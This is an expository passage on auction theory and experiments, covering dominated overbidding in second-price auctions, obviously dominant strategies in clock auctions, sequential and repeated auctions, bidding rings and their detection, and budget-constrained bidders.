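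Bidders do act out of spite when they know enough about their rivals' values. When Andreoni, Che and Kim told bidders only the range of those values, 77% of bids were truthful, the highest rate the 2008 survey had found. When they told bidders what the item was worth to each rival, truthful bidding dropped substantially, mostly because more bidders overbid.

In *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024) had 184 students in Osaka bid for two identical items under the two-unit form of Vickrey's rule, in which bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy. Some students faced other students, and others faced robots that bid at random within a range the students knew. When students got no hints about strategy, about 53% of bids against humans were above value and 25% were truthful. The pattern against robots was similar.

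These students knew how the auction worked, and at least three-quarters of each group had a perfect score on a quiz about who wins, what they pay and what they earn. They still did not see that bidding their value was the dominant strategy. Kagel and Levin had suspected in 1993 that bidders do not recognise this. To find the dominant strategy, a bidder has to ask what they would gain by bidding above their value and winning as a result, and people do not seem to ask this naturally.

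### Obviously dominant strategies

The proof that truthful bidding is optimal goes through the possible competing bids one at a time. Someone who does not reason this way might compare Ada's options of bidding 10 or 13 and notice only that 13 could win the piano for almost nothing, while 10 could lose it.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, defined the strategies that even this person can recognise as best. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative strategy S′ and at every point where S and S′ first call for different actions,

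best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S.

A "point" here is a moment when the player has to act, defined by what the player knows then, and it must be reachable under both strategies. The best and worst payoffs are taken over everything the other players and chance could still do, or could already have done without the player seeing it. Weak dominance compares S and S′ against the same behaviour by others, whereas obvious dominance requires the worst payoff from S to be at least as high as the best payoff from S′.

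In a clock auction, an ascending auction where the price rises steadily, Ada's truthful strategy is to stay until the price reaches her value of 10 and then quit. At a price of 6, quitting gets her zero, and staying until 10 gets her at least zero. At 10, quitting gets her zero, and staying longer gets her at most zero. At every price, the worst outcome of her strategy is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating from it, so the strategy is obviously dominant.

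In a sealed auction she makes one decision. If she bids 13, the best she can do is win, pay nothing and gain 10. If she bids truthfully, at 10, the worst she can do is lose and gain zero. The best result of bidding 13 is better than the worst result of bidding truthfully, so truthful bidding fails the test, as does every other bid.

Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a player can recognise it as dominant while knowing only which outcomes each course of action might lead to. Such a player cannot tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, where it makes sense to bid above one's value, because in both a bidder either wins and pays no more than their bid or loses and pays nothing. Li also proved that, for selling a single item, any procedure with obviously dominant strategies is essentially a clock auction, though the price may move differently for each bidder.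 In a clock auction, quitting when the price reaches one's value remains the best strategy even if the seller invents rivals, which is not true of truthful bidding in a sealed second-price auction.

Li tested the idea on 144 Ohio State students, who earned $37.54 each on average and played in groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half played ten clock auctions. Both halves then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount X of up to $3, and paid that bid plus X. The table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from what truthful bidding would have produced.

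| Format | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | $8.04 | $4.99 |
| Clock | $3.19 | $1.77 |
| Sealed, plus X | $3.99 | $3.69 |
| Clock, plus X | $1.83 | $1.29 |

With truthful bidding the winner would have made about $4 on average, so the typical error in the early sealed rounds was twice the winner's expected profit. The clock did better in all four comparisons. Li found a similar gap in a task without bidding, in which people divided cash prizes in order of priority. The allocation was wrong in 36% of games when they submitted ranked lists, compared with 7% when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes.

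### Which part of the clock helps

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders watch the price climb and decide as it rises whether to stay in. In Li's version, they also saw how many rivals were left. Of these three features, only deciding as the price rises makes truthful bidding obviously dominant.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated these features. They repeated Li's two auctions with about 340 students in Berlin and added three formats in between. In the first, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock that automatically dropped them out at their bids. The second also showed how many bidders remained. In the third, students bid live on a clock that hid this number.

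From the fourth round on, having bidders watch a clock after they bid removed about half of the difference in errors between Li's two formats. Having them bid live removed another 12% of the difference, which was not statistically significant, and letting them see rivals drop out removed almost 40%. Zhang (2026) points out in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that an auction with a watched clock is strategically the same as a sealed auction, so obvious dominance by itself predicts no difference between them.

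The theory did better in the first round, when students in every format bid far too low but those bidding live made much smaller errors. That advantage mostly disappeared within a round or two, and it never appeared in the unfamiliar variant with X. Students in the plain sealed auction then gradually began to overbid, until about 40% of their bids were more than €1 above value. In the other formats, including those where students watched a clock, fewer than 20% of bids were that high. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch concluded that people discover the dominant strategy through feedback, and that how they see the feedback matters a great deal.

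Zhang offers another explanation, that a clock draws attention to small comparisons. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to a bidder, bids must be in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is then $4. To compare $4 with $7, the bidder must consider three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6. To compare $4 with $5, the bidder need only consider a rival bid of $4, against which a $5 bid wins at a loss. Any bid other than $4 is worse than the bid one dollar closer to $4, so a bidder who keeps moving to the better neighbouring bid will reach $4. Someone at a clock makes this sort of comparison when deciding whether to stay for one more step. Zhang accepts that learning from feedback could also explain why the watched clock helped, and has proposed a further experiment.

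Li's later review, *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), notes that Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding starts from the ascending auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) repeats the comparison of clock and sealed-bid auctions with language models as the bidders.

### Telling people the answer

If people fail to notice the dominant strategy, one could tell them about it. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) did this in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, with groups of three bidding for two identical items at Osaka University. Before the bidding, they gave some students a sheet with the advice that bidding their values would earn them the most, whatever the others bid. They asked the students to consider whether this was true and left them free to ignore it.

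The share of truthful bids rose from 20.6% without the advice to 46.9% with it, while the share of bids above value fell from 63.4% to 45.3%. Some students might have followed the advice just to please the experimenters, so Masuda and colleagues gave the same sheet to students in an auction where winners paid their own bids, which made the advice false. There, truthful bidding rose only from 5.8% to 8.3%. Subtracting that rise leaves an effect of 23.8 percentage points on truthful bidding.

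More than half of the bids did not follow the correct advice, perhaps because the sheet's wording encouraged students to doubt what it said. Advice had a larger effect on students who understood the rules. It raised truthful bidding from 21.1% to 52.3% among students with perfect scores on a quiz about the auction, and from 19.8% to 36.1% among the rest.

Serizawa and colleagues designed a quiz to let students discover for themselves that truthful bidding is best. Students saw a bidder's values, six possible pairs of bids and various bids by rivals, and chose the pairs that would earn the most. In the last question, only the truthful pair was best against all three sets of rival bids. Compared with a quiz that only practised calculating payoffs, this quiz raised truthful bidding by about 24 percentage points against humans and 28 against robots. The gain was statistically significant only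 among students who got every question right.

Advice had a much smaller effect on who won. In the experiment by Masuda and colleagues, the winners' values added up to 96.7% of the highest possible total without advice and 97.7% with it.

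## Auctions held in sequence

Suppose an advertiser with plenty of money enters 100 second-price auctions, and each win is worth 10 to it regardless of how many others it has won. If neither the seller nor the rivals respond to past bids, the advertiser should bid 10 every time. Its total gain is the sum of its gains from each auction, and each bid affects only one of those gains, so the proof for a single auction applies to each.

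Repetition matters when the result of one auction changes what a bidder can gain in later ones. If a bidder expects later gains of W after winning now and L after losing now, then winning at price p brings v − p + W and losing brings L. The bidder therefore wants to win whenever p is below v − (L − W). As long as L and W do not depend on the bid or the price, the single-auction proof works with v − (L − W) in place of v, so the bidder should bid that amount. For the advertiser above, L and W are equal, so the best bid is v.

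L and W can differ for many reasons. Heymann and Sakhi (2026), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values and Aggregated Feedback*, study a bidder whose value depends on how long ago they last won, as it might for an advertiser who has just reached the same customer. A limited budget also makes L and W differ, because a win leaves less money for later. The simplest case is a bidder who wants only one item.

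### Two pianos, one after the other

A seller has two identical pianos and auctions them one at a time under the second-price rule. Ada, Ben and Cleo each want one piano, so whoever wins the first has nothing more to gain and W is zero. L is then the bidder's option value, which is what they can expect to gain from later auctions if they don't win this one. The best bid is value minus option value. The second auction is the last, so the option value is zero and everyone bids their value.

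Vickrey worked out the first bid for N bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common ceiling. Suppose they all use the same rule, which gives a higher bid for a higher value, and Ada considers raising her bid slightly. The increase changes the result only if the highest rival bid is just above her old one, which means her strongest rival's value is almost the same as hers.

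In that case, if she wins, she pays roughly her own bid. If she loses, the rival takes the first piano and leaves. Ada then has the highest value of anyone remaining, so she wins the second piano and pays the highest of the other N − 2 values. These all lie between 0 and v, and the highest of them averages (N−2)/(N−1) of v. If her first bid is below this figure she gains by raising it, and if it is above she gains by lowering it. In equilibrium, then,

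b = (N−2)/(N−1) × v.

With three bidders, everyone bids half their value in the first auction. Ada bids 5, Ben 4 and Cleo 2.50, and Ada gets the first piano for 4. Ben and Cleo then bid their full values, 8 and 5, and Ben gets the second piano for 5.

Truthful bidding in the first auction is now a mistake. Suppose a bidder values a piano at 5, and her two rivals have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 and bid half their values in the first auction. If she bids 5, she always wins the first piano, pays 3.33 on average and gains 1.67 on average. If she bids 2.50 in the first auction, and 5 in the second when she loses the first, her average gain over the two auctions is 2.08.

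The two pianos sell for the same price on average. If values run from 0 to 1, the second-highest of N values averages (N−1)/(N+1). The first piano's price averages (N−2)/(N−1) of that, or (N−2)/(N+1). The second piano sells for the third-highest value, which also averages (N−2)/(N+1). Selling both pianos at once at the highest rejected bid would give the same average price.

Milgrom and Weber's 1982 paper *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding, II* extended the analysis to any number of items. With private values, their rule is to imagine that your strongest remaining rival has the same value as you, and to bid what you would then expect to pay for the last item. For example, if ten bidders with uniformly distributed values each want one of four pianos, they bid two-thirds of their value for the first, three-quarters for the second, six-sevenths for the third and their full value for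 the last. These fractions rise because each sale removes one piano and one bidder, which leaves fewer pianos per bidder.

### Level prices in theory, falling prices in the saleroom

Robert Weber showed in 1983 that the expected price in each auction equals the price in the one before. His result covers identical items and risk-neutral bidders who want one each and have independent private values. Salant explains in *Sequential Auctions and Auction Design* that this is because the bidder who sets the price bids what they expect the next price to be. In the piano sale, that bidder is Ben, whose first bid of 4 is the average of the values Cleo could have below his own value of 8. Cleo's value was 5, so the price rose to 5.

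Milgrom and Weber argue that prices should drift upwards if values are not private. Prices cannot drift down, because bidders would then sit out the first round and bid later, with more information and at a better price. In a 1999 foreword, they conceded that they had never proved their conjectures for sealed auctions without price announcements, where someone might bid higher in the first round just to learn more about the winning bid.

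In practice, prices often drift down. Orley Ashenfelter's *How Auctions Work for Wine and Art* (1989) found that when identical bottles came up in lots of the same size, the price was twice as likely to fall as to rise from one lot to the next. Later lots also fetched less on average, which contradicts Weber's result. The more frequent falls alone would not contradict it, because the price can be more likely to fall than to rise even though the expected price stays level. Lebrun (2024), in *Price expectations in IPV sequential second-price auctions*, points out that this happens with two items and three bidders if high values are rarer than low ones.

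Economists have since found falling prices in sales of paintings, condominiums and cattle, among other things. There are exceptions, such as Israeli cable television licences, whose prices rose. Graddy and Ashenfelter (2019), in *Art Auctions*, count more than 30 papers on the subject. They add that auctioneers know about the pattern and disguise it, because inexperienced bidders who see identical wine sell for less later in the auction may suspect something unethical. Auctioneers usually sell the smaller lots first, so that the later, lower prices look like quantity discounts.

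In one of the clearest cases, Sotheby's in New York auctioned leases on seven identical transponders in November 1981. The transponders were relay channels on a satellite that RCA planned to launch for cable television. In order, the leases sold for $14.4 million, $14.1 million, $13.7 million, $13.5 million, $12.5 million, $10.7 million and $11.2 million.

Milgrom and Weber suspected that many firms had told their bidding agents to get a lease if they could do so for no more than a set amount. An agent with these instructions can fail by paying too much, or by getting no lease when one has sold for less than the limit. The only way to be sure of avoiding both is to stay in the bidding up to the limit in every round. If Ada, Ben and Cleo did the same, Ada would pay 8 for the first piano and Ben would pay 5 for the second. Ada could do better by skipping the first auction, because Ben would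 then win it for 5 and she would get the second piano for 5.

Later events fit this explanation. In January 1982 the Federal Communications Commission threw out the results because RCA had charged different prices for identical leases. RCA then offered the leases at a fixed $13 million, and several firms that had bid more than that in November turned them down.

In *Price differences between successive auctions are no anomaly*, de Meza and Black (1992) explained falling wine prices by a rule that lets the winner of the first lot buy the later ones at the same price. They argued that bidders pay extra in the first round for this option. Graddy and Ashenfelter object that the option lapses at once if the winner does not use it, and that if the winner does use it, the later lots sell at the first price, so prices do not fall. Prices have also fallen in sales without the option. Graddy and Ashenfelter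 put more weight on risk aversion and on buyers with orders to fill, since both kinds of bidder will pay extra to avoid winning nothing.

Other theorists have relaxed Weber's assumptions, for example by supposing that bidders dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Lebrun shows that prices can fall on average even without such changes, but only for some distributions of values and only if a bidder with a lower value sometimes beats one with a higher value. When bidders want several units, the theory in *Sequential Auctions with Multi-Unit Demand* predicts rising prices, but prices in the accompanying experiment fell on average.

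### A seller who remembers

A bidder's own bid can also raise what they pay later, if the seller uses it to set future reserve prices. Suppose an advertiser is the only bidder in 100 auctions and values each win at 10. The reserve is 2 in the first auction, and from then on the seller sets it equal to the highest bid so far. If the advertiser bids 10 in the first auction, it pays 2 and gains 8, but the reserve is then 10 in the other 99 auctions, so it gains nothing more. If it bids 2 every time, it gains 8 in each auction, or 800 in all.

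*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) notes that a nontrivial share of auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder. That bidder can win only by paying the reserve, so the reserve acts as a take-it-or-leave-it price. Sellers can use past bids to learn what reserve to set, and *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) cites a field experiment on search advertising in which doing so raised revenue. It also points out that when a buyer refuses a price, the seller doesn't see how much lower the price would have had to be.

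A patient buyer can exploit this. Suppose the seller uses a standard algorithm that tries out prices and moves towards those that earn most. If a buyer with a value of 10 refuses every price above 1, the algorithm will settle at about 1. Its regret, the gap between what it earned and what a stated benchmark would have earned, will still be low, because the usual benchmark is the best single price given what the buyer actually did. Amin and colleagues therefore chose a stricter benchmark, the revenue from the best single price if the buyer had been truthful.

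Whether a seller can keep this regret small depends on how much the buyer cares about the future. Amin and colleagues give the buyer's gain in each auction a weight, which starts at 1 and never rises, and add up the weights to get the buyer's horizon. The horizon is T for a buyer who cares equally about all T auctions. It never exceeds 100 for a buyer who gives each auction 1% less weight than the one before, however many auctions there are. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces the pricing algorithm in advance and that the buyer responds as profitably as possible.

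Their main negative result is that, with values between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm has some buyer against whom the seller's regret is at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. Against a fully patient buyer, the loss per auction therefore never shrinks towards zero. The loss arises because the buyer has a reason to refuse good prices if the seller will use the buyer's responses to set later prices. If the seller posted prices at random instead, the buyer would have no such reason, and the seller would soon have an accurate estimate of what the buyer is willing to pay.

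The proof reduces the series to a single auction in which buyers report their values truthfully. A buyer can always behave as someone with a different value would, so the seller's algorithm can do no better than such an auction. No auction of this kind collects nearly the full value from every possible buyer.

The seller can do much better with an impatient buyer. For a buyer whose value never changes, Amin and colleagues propose starting at the highest possible price and cutting it by a fixed percentage after every refusal. In a series of a million auctions with a cut of 0.1%, a truthful buyer with a value of 0.50 would refuse about 690 times before the price fell to 0.50. A strategic buyer with the same value and a horizon of 100 holds out for at most another hundred or so auctions and then pays at least 0.45 for the rest of the series, because holding out longer would cost more than it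 saves. Amin and colleagues think advertisers are usually impatient. An advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release, and someone who looked at a product yesterday is a better prospect than someone who looked last month.

With several bidders, each is also unsure what the others will do. Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, deals with this by having the seller set a separate reserve price for each bidder, too high in each round for all but one to sensibly buy. The seller learns about the bidders one at a time and drops those who seem not to have the highest value. If values are fixed and bidders discount the future, the seller's regret grows very slowly with the number of rounds T, in proportion to log log T.

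These results depend on the seller sticking to the announced algorithm. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Budget-Constrained Buyers Under Limited Commitment*, Balseiro, Besbes and Weintraub (2019) observe that publishers who sell advertising space do not always commit to the rules of their future auctions. In their model, the seller can promise only the rules of the current auction. Buyers draw a new value each time from a known distribution, so past bids do not help predict the next value. If budgets are ample, the seller does best by repeating the ordinary revenue-maximising auction.

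A platform may also be learning how well advertisers perform, as well as their values. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) considers platforms that score advertisers in addition to taking their bids, and that give a newcomer a high score before they have evidence for it. If that score raises the price an established advertiser pays, the established advertiser can bid low for a while and let the newcomer win. The platform then sees how the newcomer performs and may lower the newcomer's score. Only an advertiser who cares about later auctions has a reason to do this.

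### Rivals who remember

Ada and Ben now run piano shops and meet at an auction every week. No other buyers come, there is no reserve, and each week each shop has a new value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If both bid their values, each gains 1.67 a week on average. They could instead take turns, with one bidding its value and the other bidding nothing. The shop whose turn it is gets a piano for free and gains 5 on average, so each shop averages 2.50 a week.

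Ben is most tempted to cheat when it is Ada's turn and his own value is 10. If he bids 10, he wins, pays Ada's bid and gains 5 on average. Ada notices, and from then on both bid their values every week. Nobody has to enforce this punishment, because truthful bidding is already an equilibrium.

Let δ be the worth today of a gain of 1 next week. If Ben keeps to the arrangement, he gains 5 next week and every second week after that, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²) today. If he cheats, he gains 5 now and 5/3 in every later week. He keeps to it if

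5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 5 + 5δ/(3(1 − δ)),

which simplifies to δ² + δ ≥ 3/2, so δ must be at least 0.82. If the shops do not mind waiting for money but may stop meeting, δ is the chance that there will be another auction next week.

As in a one-off ring, cheating is more tempting in a first-price auction. Ben can outbid Ada, pay almost nothing and gain nearly 10, so the threshold for δ rises to 0.91. In a second-price auction, Ada can bid 10 whenever it is her turn, which removes the temptation, as Cleo's bid of 20 did. Taking turns then works however impatient they are, but Ada risks paying more than her value if Ben bids anyway.

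Taking turns is wasteful, because the piano often goes to the shop that values it less. The winner's value averages 5, while the higher of the two values averages 6.67. The shops can't ask each other who values the piano more, because both would say 10. Payments between members, like those through Graham and Marshall's banker, would solve this. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn (2004) recount in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* that promises about future auctions work almost as well as cash if the members are patient and can talk before each sale.

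Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, designed a scheme of this kind. The bidders report to one another before each auction, and the history of their reports helps determine who wins, so a bidder can win today in exchange for lower gains later. Aoyagi proved that, with independent private values, this earns the ring strictly more than any scheme based only on the current reports. Vergote, in *Collusion in repeated auctions*, found a simpler scheme that can recover up to a third of the gain lost by taking turns. In the piano example, recovering a third would raise the shops' combined gain from 5 a week to about 5.56.

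Bidders who cannot talk can still collude. *Endogenous Bid Rotation in Repeated Auctions* (2013) describes a scheme that earns two bidders more than taking turns would, without their communicating or paying each other. In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, bidders learn only who won each past auction, and a bidder who has never won is anonymous to the rest. This limits what impatient bidders can achieve, but sufficiently patient bidders can overcome the limit. Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn found that the limits on collusion loosen as the number of bidders grows, and that large rings can come close to full efficiency even if their members observe very little.

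In laboratory experiments reported in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran repeated ascending auctions for several items at once. Bidders could not communicate, but they often coordinated on low prices anyway.

Bidding rings usually do communicate in practice. Aoyagi (2007) reports that in 2001 the Japan Fair Trade Commission warned 928 firms in 33 cases of collusion over government contracts, and that in every case the firms had agreed on the winning bidder beforehand. These rings also have to deal with members who cheat. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a ring, known from court documents, that hid the chosen winner's bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who doesn't know that bid has to bid lower, and so give up more profit, to be sure of undercutting it.

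Firms may take turns winning without colluding, because a builder who has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues therefore study auctions with very close winning and losing bids in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*. If firms are competing, near-equal bids suggest near-equal costs, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar records of recent wins. If the narrow losers are regularly the firms that won last time, differences in cost are unlikely to be the reason.

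The seller can use reserve prices to reduce buyers' gains from collusion. In a model by Larionov (2023), each buyer's value is either high or low, all bids are public, and the seller can set reserves but cannot commit to future ones. The model has an equilibrium in which a sufficiently patient seller captures almost everything that the colluding buyers would otherwise gain.

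## Budgets when rivals are few

Suppose Ada still values the piano at 10 but has only 6 to spend and cannot borrow. If the highest competing bid, p, is below 6, she can afford the piano and gains by buying it. If p is between 6 and 10, she would gain by buying it but cannot pay. If p is above 10, she does not want it at that price. She therefore does best to bid 6, the smaller of her value and her budget. *Auctions with Budget-Constrained Buyers* (Che and Gale, 1994) shows that this is a dominant strategy as long as a winner who fails to pay faces a small penalty.

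Ben, who has plenty of money, bids 8 and Cleo bids 5. Ben gets the piano for 6 although Ada values it more, so the allocation is no longer efficient. No later deal between them can correct this, because Ada can offer Ben at most 6 for something he values at 8. The outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could make anyone, including the seller, better off without making someone else worse off. The seller could not do better by giving the piano to whoever reports the highest value, because bidders could freely exaggerate values they didn't have to back with money.

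### Why first-price rules earn more

Revenue equivalence also fails when bidders have limited budgets. Suppose an item is worth 15 to each of three bidders, and each has a privately known budget that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Everyone bids their whole budget under both the first-price and the second-price rule. The seller therefore collects the largest budget in a first-price auction, which averages 7.5, and the second-largest in a second-price auction, which averages 5.

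The ranking is the same if the bidders have equal budgets and different values. Suppose all three bidders have a budget of 7 and their values are uniform between 0 and 10. Under the first-price rule, they bid two-thirds of their value, which is never more than 6.67, so the budget has no effect and the seller's average revenue is 5. Under the second-price rule, anyone with a value above 7 bids 7, and average revenue falls to 4.77. In about a fifth of these second-price auctions, two or more bidders tie at 7, and the winner may not be the one who values the item most. Bidders reach their budgets less often under the first-price rule because they bid less than their values.

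In *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (1998), Che and Gale let bidders' values and budgets both vary and kept both private. When bidders face absolute spending limits, the first-price rule brings in more revenue on average than the second-price rule and produces more total value for the seller and bidders together. The revenue ranking still holds if bidders can borrow. The result assumes private values, bidders whose values and budgets are drawn from the same distribution, and conditions on that distribution which ensure that first-price bidders bid the smaller of their budget and a smoothly rising function of their value.

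*First-price auctions with budget constraints* (Kotowski, 2020) gives an example in which budgets push some first-price bids up. Two bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each has a budget of 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. Without budgets, each would bid half their value. If both still did so, up to their budgets, a bidder with a budget of 3/4 and a value just under 1/2 would bid just under 1/4 and win half the time. By bidding slightly over 1/4 instead, this bidder would beat every rival with the small budget and win three-quarters of the time. In equilibrium, a bidder with the large budget jumps from a bid of 1/6 to a bid of 1/4 as their value passes 1/3. Kotowski also repeats a warning from Fang and Parreiras that a lemma in Che and Gale's article may need further assumptions.

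A seller can raise more than a first-price or second-price auction does, because each of those takes money from only one bidder. Suppose the item is worth 15 to everyone and the three bidders have budgets of 7, 5 and 2. A first-price auction collects 7 and a second-price auction collects 5. If the seller instead offers 15 lottery tickets at 1 each, every ticket is worth its price, the bidders can spend their whole budgets, and the seller collects 14. Che and Gale did not recommend lotteries to private sellers, because most American states prohibit gambling.

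### Several units and private budgets

With a single item, a second-price auction in which everyone bids the smaller of their value and budget is truthful and Pareto optimal. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012) proved in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* that when two or more identical units are for sale, no auction can both make truthful reporting of values and budgets a dominant strategy and always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. In their model, each bidder has a constant value per unit and a hard budget, both private. The theorem covers auctions that don't use randomness, never charge bidders more than their value or budget, and never pay out more money than they take in.

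Lawrence Ausubel's clinching auction shows the difficulty most clearly. The price per unit rises, and each bidder demands as many units as they want and can afford. When a bidder's rivals together demand fewer units than remain, that bidder "clinches" the difference at the current price. Suppose two pianos are for sale, Ada can spend 10, Ben can spend 8, and each values every piano at 20. When the price passes 4, Ben can afford only one piano, so Ada clinches one for 4 and has 6 left. When the price passes 6, Ada drops out and Ben gets the other piano for 6.

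Suppose Ben claims to have 9 instead of 8. He seems able to afford two pianos until the price passes 4.50, so Ada pays 4.50 for hers and has 5.50 left. She then drops out of the bidding for the second piano sooner, and Ben pays 5.50. Overstating his budget has saved him 0.50, and nobody finds out because he can still pay the price.

If the auctioneer already knows the budgets, Ben cannot do this. Dobzinski and colleagues showed that the clinching auction is then both truthful and Pareto optimal, and that with two bidders it is the only such auction, apart from special cases such as ties. They used this uniqueness to prove that no auction can be both truthful and Pareto optimal when budgets are private. Yi (2023), in *A note on the impossibility of multi-unit auctions with budget-constrained bidders*, extended the impossibility to bidders who value each additional unit less than the one before.

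Randomising payments can discourage bidders from overstating their budgets. Suppose Ben is charged either his whole stated budget or nothing, at random, so that he pays 5.50 on average. If he claimed a budget of 9, he would sometimes owe 9, which he could not pay. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) gives a randomised auction that is truthful and Pareto optimal even though budgets are private. It applies to goods that can be divided into any fractions. Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether a similar auction exists for whole units.

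### Two auctions and two firms

Ben's trick works without a false report when a seller holds ordinary second-price auctions one after another. Suppose two firms compete for two items. The first item is worth 50 to each firm and the second is worth 100. One firm has a total budget of 100, the other has 80, and each knows the other's budget. Bids are whole numbers, and a coin toss settles ties.

The second auction is the last, so each firm bids the smaller of 100 and the money it has left. From this we can work out what each firm ends up with for any price in the first auction.

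| Price of first item | If the richer firm wins it: richer, poorer | If the poorer firm wins it: richer, poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55, 0 | 35, 35 |
| 24 | 26, 24 | 44, 26 |
| 30 | 20, 30 | 50, 20 |
| 50 | 0, 50 | 70, 0 |

At a price of 15, the richer firm wants to win the first item, because it would have 85 left and could also buy the second for 80. Above 20, it can't afford both and would rather let the poorer firm have the first item. The poorer firm wants the first item at any price below 25. Above 25, it would rather lose the first item and buy the second.

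First-round bids of 24 from the richer firm and 25 from the poorer firm form an equilibrium. The poorer firm wins, pays 24, gains 26 and has 56 left. The richer firm then buys the second item for 56 and gains 44. If the richer firm bid above 25, it would win the first item for 25, have 75 left and lose the second item to a bid of 80, so it would gain only 25. If it bid below 24, it would still lose the first item, but the poorer firm would have more money left, which would raise the price of the second. If the poorer firm bid 23, it would lose the first item, buy the second for the 77 the richer firm had left, and gain 23. If it bid below 20, it would lose both items. Either firm would also do worse on average by tying the other's bid.

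Truthful bidding does badly here. If both firms bid 50 for the first item, the winner pays 50 for something worth 50 and gains nothing. The loser then gets the second item cheaply and gains 50 or 70.

The single-auction proof fails here because it assumes that a loser gets the same payoff whatever they bid. In this case, the losing bid sets what the rival pays, and so how much money the rival has left. The richer firm bids 24 so that the poorer firm will win and have 24 less in its budget. The tactic requires a rival who will bid from the same budget in the next auction, so it matters much less to an advertiser facing many anonymous rivals.

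### Draining a rival

Benoît and Krishna's *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (1999) analyses this tactic in pairs of ascending auctions where every bidder knows all the values and budgets. In one example, the first item is worth 14 to one bidder and 8 to the other, and the second item is worth 3 to both. The first bidder has a budget of 13 and the second has 11. The second bidder keeps bidding on the first item up to 11, although it is worth only 8 to them. The first bidder buys it for 11 and has 2 left, so the second bidder gets the other item for 2. The seller collects 13, compared with 8 + 3 = 11 if the bidders had no budget limits.

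Bidding between 8 and 11 raises the price for the rival and wins nothing, but it is profitable unless the rival drops out early. The bidder therefore has to know roughly what the rival can and will pay. Benoît and Krishna cite Salant's account of how GTE, an American telephone company, prepared for the federal auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s. Assessing rivals' budgets was a primary part of that preparation, and Salant describes the advantages of bidding on less important licences to make rivals spend money there.

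Budgets can matter even when they look large. For example, two items worth 50 and 40 to everyone are sold in turn to three bidders with budgets of 100, 80 and 20. The richest bidder could buy both at full value, but if it pays 50 for the first, the second sells for 40 and it gains nothing. It does better to let the bidder with 80 win the first item for just under 50. That bidder then has just over 30 left, so the richest can buy the second item for just over 30 and gain about 10. The seller collects about 80 instead of 90.

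When the first winner's leftover money sets the price of the second item, the two prices add up to that bidder's budget. In the example of the two firms, the seller collects 24 + 56 = 80, the poorer firm's whole budget. A seller in this position wants the richer bidder to win first. Benoît and Krishna reason that this is more likely if the more valuable item is sold first, and they prove that this order never brings in less than the reverse and sometimes brings in more. The proof assumes two items, each worth the same to all bidders, ascending auctions and full information.

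Sometimes the order of sale makes no difference. If the two firms bid for the item worth 100 first, bids of 74 and 75 form an equilibrium, the firms again gain 44 and 26, and the seller again collects 80. In an example from *Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information*, the order changes the seller's revenue. The items are worth 200 and 60, and the budgets are 130 and 60. If the item worth 200 comes first, the richer bidder buys both items at 60 each, and the seller collects 120. If it comes second, the richer bidder lets the other bidder win the smaller item at some price p above 30 and then pays only 60 − p for the larger one, so the seller collects 60 in total.

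Auction houses also consider other things, such as using lesser lots to build bidders' interest. Benoît and Krishna looked at eight Cézannes that Sotheby's sold in November 1997 and found no steady pattern in the prices. The first sold for $0.3 million, prices peaked at $5.9 million for the sixth, and the last sold for $0.7 million. A Sotheby's representative told them that the auction house considered buyers' budgets, among other factors.

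A reserve price can raise revenue here even if no item ever sells at the reserve. Suppose the items are worth 10 and 4 and the budgets are 9 and 6.50. Without a reserve, the richer bidder lets the other buy the first item for 6.50 and gets the second for nothing. With a reserve of 1 on the second item, the richer bidder would gain only 3 by waiting for it, but gains 3.50 by buying the first item for 6.50. So the richer bidder buys the first item, and the other buys the second for 2.50, which is all the richer bidder has left to bid. The seller collects 9 instead of 6.50.

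Benoît and Krishna also ask why large companies, which could borrow, bid on fixed budgets. In their model, two bidders choose budgets before the auctions begin. If the items are worth 10 and 6 and both bidders bring 16 or more, competition takes all their profit. If one brings 11 and the other brings 5, the poorer bidder buys the first item for 5 and the richer gets the second free. The poorer bidder gains 5 and the richer gains 6, and neither could do better with a different budget. The bidders need not commit to these budgets, because an agent who could ask head office for more money during the auctions would have no reason to do so. Benoît and Krishna prove that, with two bidders, at least one always chooses a budget smaller than the value of the better item, provided that the two items together are worth at most slightly more than the sum of their separate values. With three bidders,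 it is also possible for everyone to bring ample money.

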